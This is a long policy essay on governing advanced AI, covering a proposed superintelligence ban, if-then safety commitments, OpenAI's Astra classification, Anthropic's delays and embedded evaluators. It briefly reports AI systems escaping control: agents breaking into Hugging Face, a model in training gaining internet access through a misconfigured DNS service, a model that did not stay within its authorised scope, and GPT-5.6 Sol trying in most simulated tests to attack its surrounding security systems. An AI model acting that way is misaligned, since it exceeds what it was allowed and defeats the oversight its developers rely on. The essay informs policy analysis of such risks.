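Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". In his view, nobody can find out whether a superintelligence meets the Statement's safety condition by speculating, so somebody has to build it, or at least large parts of it, in a controlled setting. A ban would forbid that, so governments would have to license one group to do the work. That group would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in history, under the control of the same governments that already have armies and police. "This sounds to me like the worst possible way to build superintelligence," he wrote in a post quoted in the Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

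Ball added an objection about definitions when he debated Tegmark a month later (transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He said a ban needs a statute, and a statute needs a definition, which would probably cover many things people want. He imagined a future model, GPT-7, that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up science and AI research, and writes code and reasons about law better than any person. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would be inherently dangerous. A law banning any AI that can outdo the best mathematicians would cover this GPT-7, whatever its other abilities.

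The argument about monopoly is weaker than the one about definitions, because Ball assumes that the world will eventually want to build superintelligence and must therefore appoint a builder. But the signatories don't ask anyone to satisfy the two conditions for lifting the prohibition. If scientists never agree that superintelligence is safe, the prohibition could simply continue. Ball's argument is stronger if people do want it lifted one day, because the Statement doesn't explain how to get from a ban to a consensus, and a licensed monopoly is one fairly obvious way.

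### Sharing an aim before defining it

According to Zvi, Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence. In the debate, Tegmark called the Statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature" and gave the laws against child pornography as another example. He said opponents could have asked whether a child is someone under 16 or under 18, but broad agreement that there should be some ban gave experts a reason to settle the details.

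Reforms often do happen in the order Tegmark describes, but opponents of child labour could point to a nine-year-old working in a mill. They all agreed about that case and disagreed only about borderline ones, such as a fifteen-year-old on the family farm. Nobody can point to a superintelligence, so supporters of a ban may have quite different systems in mind. Tegmark pictures robots that can build their own factories and no longer need people, while someone else may picture a very capable chatbot.

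Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the Statement on different grounds. In Zvi's summary, he argued that people can state a shared value without a plan for carrying it out, because this creates common knowledge that they care. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators privately want limits on superintelligence, but each believes that hardly anyone agrees, so none will risk proposing a bill. If all 60 sign a public statement, each learns that the others agree and that the others know it too. A bill then becomes possible, and specific plans can come later. Alexander also asked why the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

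Ball accepted a comparison with the campaign to abolish slavery and said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had been unconditional. "It is the 'until proven safe' issue that concerns me," he wrote. He didn't understand how existing research could proceed under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball. Zvi agreed with Kokotajlo and doubted that Ball would really have kept quiet.

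Ball's position makes more sense than it first seems to, because a conditional ban requires somebody not only to recognise a forbidden system, as a permanent ban does, but also to decide what counts as evidence of safety and who may gather it. However, "until proven safe" is Ball's wording. The Statement asks for a scientific consensus, which is less strict because scientists often reach a consensus without proof. Zvi thinks nobody could ever prove that a superintelligence was safe, and that people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things.

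### From a ban to a licence

Under questioning, Tegmark described something other than a ban. He said a law needn't define superintelligence at all. It could list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that a new system won't cause them. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. It would have been foolish, he said, to ban only drugs that cause babies to be born without arms or legs, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Regulators ask for a trial that measures all the side effects. (Tegmark said the drug had harmed over 100,000 American babies, which is wrong. American regulators never approved it in those years, so the country escaped most of the harm, which makes his case for prior approval stronger.)

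Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system rather than a prohibition. He had two main objections. The first was that a regulator with authority over such a general technology would attract every group with something to lose. Ball said he wouldn't worry much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected it to vote no every time. But a panel that included trade unions and other interested parties might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. His second objection was that regulators lock in the assumptions of their day. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, tests drugs for their average effect on large groups, which works badly for some diseases now that doctors want to tailor treatments to individual patients.

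Ball preferred to let courts award damages after a product causes harm, and to write standards gradually from experience. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded that lawsuits don't deal well with extreme risks, since the damages could exceed the wealth of the largest company. He expected safety standards for general AI models to develop over a decade or more, and agreed with Tegmark that this might be after superintelligence.

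That exchange is probably the most useful in the debate because it shows that more detail wouldn't have brought the two men together. Ball put the chance of AI seizing control and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI has no equivalent of a drug regulator. With estimates that far apart, Ball would reject many well-specified measures that Tegmark considers the minimum.

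Tegmark ended with a much smaller request, that before launching a system, companies make a good quantitative case that it won't overthrow the American government. This is a demand for a safety case, and a legislator could begin to draft such a requirement. The podcaster who introduced the debate on The Cognitive Revolution had signed the Statement himself, but he disliked the idea of a drug-style regulator for AI. He admitted that having to rely on that comparison supported Ball's view that turning the Statement into effective policy won't be easy.

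### What a detailed ban looks like

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes what the prohibition in the Statement could involve. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote the paper and presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

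The proposed agreement avoids Ball's problem of definition by limiting training instead of intelligence. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), or a trillion trillion. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The low limit confirms part of Ball's prediction, since a rule that avoids defining superintelligence has to forbid many systems that are nowhere near it.

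A limit on computation wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below even the threshold for monitoring. They would therefore also restrict research into better general methods, while allowing work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

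Neither the United States nor China would trust the other to comply, so a large part of the plan covers how to check compliance. Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and intelligence work, and track new ones as they left the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips in those facilities, at least at first. They would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few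 enough for governments to interview.

Countries that refused to join would face export controls, then sanctions, and possibly other action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues think the whole world has to take part. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. A legislator considering a purely national ban should ask its sponsors how they would persuade other countries to follow.

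Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate. They suggest years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The last looks a lot like the sanctioned builder that Ball feared. They also leave open where governments should finally set the thresholds, how long the halt would last (possibly decades), and what leaders should do if they suspect a secret project that might succeed despite the halt.

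They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They answer that the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a reasonable reply to Ball's complaint about unchecked power, but it depends on superintelligence being achievable fairly soon. If it isn't, governments would have taken on new powers to prevent a danger that wasn't close.

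The draft shows that supporters of a prohibition can specify one, and it lets critics examine the details. An engineer can ask whether a group could train a model across many small sites, and an economist can estimate what the limits would cost. But the draft also shows why a short statement attracts more signatures, since many people who oppose a race to superintelligence might not agree to let inspectors interview researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence between countries.

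### When Ball would act early

A month before the Statement appeared, Ball said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that early rules tend to become permanent even when they turn out to be wrong. "You can do small things now, but you can't take big ambitious steps yet," he said, because too little is known about the technology.

His example was a model that can learn new skills while it works, such as driving a machine it has never seen. Engineers might achieve this by giving the model an enormous working memory, and the rules for today's models would then need little change. Or they might find a way for the model to keep changing in response to experience. A safety test before release would then be much less informative, because the model people were using a month later would no longer be the one that had passed. Anyone writing a law now would have to assume one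 approach or the other.

Ball makes an exception for well-defined threats, and his clearest example is post-quantum cryptography. Researchers are close to mathematically certain that a large enough quantum computer could break today's encryption, and they know what to replace it with. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class, though the possible measures there are more varied. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, adds another exception in his summary of Ball's position: measures that would help in almost any future, such as requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks and protecting employees who report dangers.

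One test of a proposal is whether the threat is well defined or, if it isn't, whether the measure would be useful however AI develops. The Statement fails on both counts. The draft agreement defines its measures much better than the threat, and most of them would be wasted if superintelligence proved to be far off. A rule requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA passes the test, because it would help to stop someone from making a pathogen whether or not they used AI.

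Wiblin objected to Ball that a government may not have time to prepare if it waits until the danger is clear. Rules that start early also give officials a chance to find out what works. Ball answered that he needs much more confidence to impose a policy on millions of people than to bet his own money, and that being 60 or 70% sure of a vision of the future isn't enough. This is sensible for a measure that is hard to undo, but it sets the same standard whether a mistake would waste a little money or kill a great many people. The right time to act also depends partly on how long the remedy takes, as with the asteroid YR4, and the inspectors and chip registers in the draft agreement would take years to set up.

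Ball changes his mind when the evidence changes. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of the most advanced models. About a month after the final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and he concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was well within sight. The next year he supported a milder successor, SB 53. The result of his test can therefore change within months, so anyone who relies on it has to keep applying it.

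### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposed another test in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation but hadn't explained precisely what he meant. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when a less restrictive measure could deal with the risk. It is also more extraordinary if it limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. A measure can be extraordinary without having all three features, but each one it has means it needs a stronger justification.

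The table applies these marks to four kinds of measure.

| Measure | Does it act on undemonstrated harm? | Does it restrict people who aren't responsible? | Does it bypass normal government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prohibition in the Statement | Yes | It depends on the law that follows | It depends on the law that follows |
| The draft international agreement | Yes | Yes, including researchers and owners of chips | Not if legislatures approve it, though a small council could change it later |
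| An emergency order that blocks a model's release | Usually | Yes, if the fear is that criminals will misuse the model | Yes |
| A law that makes developers publish their safety plans | Partly | Only slightly | No |

Kapoor and Narayanan were writing mainly about misuse, and the mark about responsibility fits misuse best. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the company that made the chatbot is at most indirectly responsible, and restricting the company also burdens its innocent customers. But if a company's own system escapes its control, the company itself caused the harm. By this standard, a rule against building uncontrollable systems is much less extraordinary than a rule against selling useful ones.

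Kapoor and Narayanan also ask people who propose extraordinary measures to specify where they would stop. For example, they could say whether they would restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, require approval for every new release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan expect proponents who can't answer to demand more as AI improves. They describe earlier attempts at control that went too far. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

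These examples show that governments sometimes overreach and later retreat, but Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a case in which the new powers stayed. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted much more surveillance by the FBI.

Scher and colleagues do better on this test than Thompson because they give numbers, but their limits are designed to be revised. A council that began with only the United States and China could change the thresholds, and would probably have to tighten them if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. The ban on research might also expand to cover new approaches to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan predict this escalation. Supporters of the agreement can fairly reply that nobody can set a permanent limit for a technology that keeps changing, but they could still specify who may tighten the rules, by what vote, and when the rules expire unless legislatures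 renew them.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. But they don't treat every restriction as extreme. They consider America's export controls on chips a modest intervention and place voluntary testing before release fairly low on their scale.

### Laws that name the risks

Some lawmakers have taken almost the opposite approach to the Statement. They name the risks and leave many of the measures to the developers.

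The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for other risks to society as a whole.

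A company that signs must write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce these risks, and a report on each model. In the report, it must justify its decision that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is especially useful because it makes the company state in advance what would prove it wrong, which people on both sides of the argument about superintelligence seldom do.

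California's SB 53 defines its subject, catastrophic risk, more narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

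Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, including those from models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework.

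Defining a harm so exactly makes the law easier to apply, but it also excludes some harms. California's list omits manipulation, which is on the European list. The attack on Hugging Face involved agents acting without oversight, but nobody has reported anything close to $1 billion in damage, so by California's definition it was only a warning of a catastrophe. An accumulative risk, in which many small harms gradually weaken a country, would never count, because no single incident would be large enough.

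SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Ball supports the law but regrets that it relies on a computation threshold, which he expects to become outdated. He would prefer to identify the companies that matter by their spending on research and development, which they already track for tax purposes and have little reason to understate.

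Both texts also leave developers considerable freedom to decide what is safe enough, including where to set many thresholds for stronger safeguards. A company could write an undemanding framework and follow it perfectly. Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits, which can show whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the results match what it published. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan won't reveal that the plan was weak. A comparison of audit rules should therefore consider the standard the auditor applies, who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether the audit covers unreleased models.

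Ball has suggested modeling this on bank supervision. American bank supervisors can issue a "matter requiring attention" to warn a bank about a practice that breaks no rule but could get out of hand, then check months later what the bank has done about it. He wants private bodies, licensed and occasionally audited by the government, to supervise AI companies in a similar way. A supervisor with that power could have asked OpenAI about the isolation of its test environments before any agent got out, even if no law yet covered the subject.

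## Agreeing in advance what will trigger action

A legislator who finds the evidence for a restriction too weak can still say now what evidence would be strong enough. One way to do this is an if-then commitment, which requires safeguard Y to be in place if a model turns out to have capability X. People who expect X next year and people who think it will never happen can both agree to that, because it requires little of them until X appears. It also addresses much of the complaint that preparation is unfocused, since writing the commitment requires naming a danger and a measure.

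Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He had worked on the idea with METR the year before. He discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic and that, through her, he has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's example is the danger that AI could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A commitment about this danger must specify a capability, a test, a safeguard and a deadline.

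He calls the capability a tripwire. The more common term is capability threshold, meaning a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

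Nobody can run that experiment, so testers need substitutes. They could ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or have a human expert play the part of the AI over Slack to find out where novices need help. Most tests in 2024 were simpler, such as exam questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably can't advise a terrorist, but passing doesn't show that it can. A model might also do better with prompts or tools that the testers didn't try. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when tests show that the capability is near.

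He proposes two safeguards. The model must reliably keep the advice from even a determined user, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second safeguard is needed because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

The deadline for safeguards depends on when a model gains the capability. A developer must have them ready before it deploys, or even stores, such a model, and must stop if they aren't ready. Suppose a company needs 18 months to secure its weights and expects the capability in 24 months, which leaves six months to spare. If the capability arrives in 12 months instead, the company will have to halt for six months even if it starts the security work today.

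Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary commitments to keep companies away from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He hoped that companies would try out the practices and that regulators could then adopt what worked, perhaps as early as 2026. He also thought the method was a poor fit for accumulative risks.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds of this kind. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

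In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, and it acted without waiting to be certain. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

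By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it has put at that level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) cites as evidence an expert-led test in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a file in the browser let the model run commands on the computer. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers and trained Astra to refuse more requests. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

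That is a large improvement, but Karnofsky's standard requires a determined user to fail reliably. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on other layers to catch that person, such as programs that scan conversations and stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

OpenAI had defined the capability much more precisely than the safeguard. Its framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. In July an outsider could have predicted that a Critical model would trigger some response, but not whether OpenAI would pause for two weeks or two years.

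Two later decisions didn't depend on a capability threshold. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured DNS service, part of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By November, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had followed.

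The Critical threshold concerns a model's capabilities, whereas GPT-6.1 failed because of how it tended to behave. In both cases OpenAI stopped after seeing misbehaviour, which is good evidence that it will sometimes accept a delay. It is weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because outsiders can't predict or enforce a trigger that a company chooses at the time. OpenAI has since made its procedure more regular by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

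### Anthropic drops a pledge and then delays anyway

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing deployment and development whenever necessary to have the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it revised the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

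Karnofsky had already suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a company if someone who ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. But Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor a few months behind counts as close, the clause will nearly always apply.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that he attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety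 work.

The company therefore slowed down even though it had given up its pledge to pause. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, but outsiders can't tell from that what would satisfy him. He also wants legislation "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match.

A company that drops a pledge and then asks for a law is less inconsistent than it looks, because the law would also restrain its rivals, which the pledge did not. An American law still wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of theirs.

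### Looking for a shared measure

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

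OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next word 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given four words equal probability each time. Better models have lower perplexity, and it can keep falling after a model has got full marks in every exam.

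But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity and very different abilities. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity values over time, but they come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also gives no number for the limits and leaves open who would enforce them. So far it specifies only a kind of trigger, so a company couldn't yet violate it.

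### How commitments fail

A test can become unreliable as models grow more capable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A commitment that took effect at 8 hours could still use this measure, but one that took effect at 40 hours couldn't, because METR might be unable to tell a model at 20 hours from one at 60.

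Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write attacks, had a similar problem. OpenAI also worried that the test material had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

Harder tests solve this for a while. A commitment can also specify what happens once a test stops being informative. For example, it can require the developer to treat the threshold as crossed until it can show otherwise. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August came close to this rule.

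The danger may also come before a test triggers action. Agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI didn't class any model as Critical until September. Astra wasn't among those agents. OpenAI later gave Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks, with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. On this evidence, the less capable model was more dangerous, which a threshold based only on capability would miss. However, Astra may have been better at recognising a trap.

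*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for the most powerful nations to sign if-then commitments. One reader replied by asking whether the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The natural answer is to set the trigger far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare safeguards. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 16 hours, horizons double every four months, and the safeguard takes a year to build. Developers would then have to start building it three doublings earlier, when models reached a horizon of 2 hours.

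A company can also rewrite its rule. Under OpenAI's first framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, the company could develop a model further only if its risk was High or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI keep developing a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules may often give the same result, but the newer one depends more on judgement. But not every revision loosens a rule. In August OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, after admitting that its monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. Readers can judge a revision by whether it permits anything the old rule prohibited.

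*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a stricter check, which is to ask what commitments people would have written in 2020. Its answer is a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that companies should now pause because models have done, or nearly done, everything on its list of such behaviours. The argument is weakened by the list having been written in hindsight, and people in 2020 might have had a much more dangerous kind of deception in mind. But the post identifies a real risk that people get used to each warning sign as it appears and move the trigger further away.

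Finally, a company can break its rule without anyone noticing, or apply it leniently. Most of what outsiders know about Astra's classification comes from OpenAI.

### What the remedies would fix

The table compares four proposed remedies with these failures.

| Remedy | The test reaches its ceiling | The danger comes first | The company rewrites the rule | Outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
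| Harder tests and a wider buffer | Helps until models master the new tests | Helps if progress is gradual | No help | No help |
| Outside evaluators, by agreement with the company | Helps, because they can study more than scores | Helps if they see models in training | They can publicise it | Helps, within the access they get |
| Audits that the law requires | Little help | Helps if they cover training | They can reveal it, but the new rule may still stand | Helps |
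| Thresholds set by law | No help | No help unless the law also covers behaviour | Prevents it | Needs audits as well |

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Outside testers have usually received a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before then. Much of the risk also depends on things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument, because the trouble began well before any release.

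Anthropic gave six METR staff such access in October, on terms described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories that it agreed to beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. Customer data, legally privileged conversations and the design of the models remain mostly closed to METR.

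After looking at internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI's help. Anthropic had reported in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its progress. The two findings are compatible because METR's estimate includes every cause of the acceleration. METR's is more useful for a trigger because Anthropic didn't write it.

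Six evaluators can't inspect everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the choices, but complains in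 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the evaluators get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties.

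Staff must also feel free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprinted CNBC report. Whoever is right, a dispute like this could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

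All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could narrow an evaluator's access just as a threshold came near. A law could prevent that. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, as well as embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. Illinois' SB 315, which requires audits, is an early attempt at such a law.

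Even in a mandatory audit, the auditor needs something definite to check. If a law requires only that safeguards match a model's capabilities, the auditor and the company will argue about what counts as a match, probably while an expensive model waits for release. Legislators can avoid some of that by defining the required response as precisely as the capability that triggers it. For a model at OpenAI's Critical level, for example, they could require outside hackers to spend a fixed number of weeks trying to get past the safeguards, and require the developer to delay release until the hackers fail.

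## Preparing for dangers nobody can name yet

If-then commitments only work for dangers that somebody has thought of. A company that tests its models for hacking and weapons advice may learn nothing about a harm that involves neither. Critics can fairly ask what a government would do or buy to prepare for a danger that nobody has identified. Public health officials have had to answer the same question about diseases.

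### Disease X

In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a list of diseases that urgently needed research because they could cause an emergency and had no effective drugs or vaccines. Most were familiar, such as Ebola, Lassa fever and Zika, but the list also included "Disease X". According to CNN's *World Health Organization gets ready for 'Disease X'* (2018), the name stands for the possibility that a pathogen not yet known to cause disease in people could start a serious international epidemic.

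Nobody can make a vaccine against Disease X, but much of the work behind a vaccine is the same for many diseases. Researchers need a way to deliver the vaccine into the body, factories to make it, hospitals that can run trials, and rules for approving it quickly. Only the part that teaches the immune system to recognise the pathogen has to wait for the outbreak. WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* calls the shared work "cross-cutting".

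Some preparation for unknown viruses had begun before COVID-19. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, paid the University of Queensland to develop a method that researchers could quickly adapt to a new virus. In 2020 the university used it to make a COVID-19 vaccine, which reached human trials within months. The developers then abandoned the vaccine because people who received it could falsely test positive for HIV. Oxford's successful COVID-19 vaccine used a method that Oxford researchers had already used in a MERS vaccine tested in people.

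MERS, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus, and WHO had put both MERS and SARS on the 2018 list by name. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the vaccines' speed came from Disease X and how much from work on MERS and SARS. The episode is better evidence for preparing against a family of dangers than against wholly unknown ones. Similarly, research on AI agents that tamper with their scoring programs might help with some related misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet, but would probably do little about a different kind of danger.

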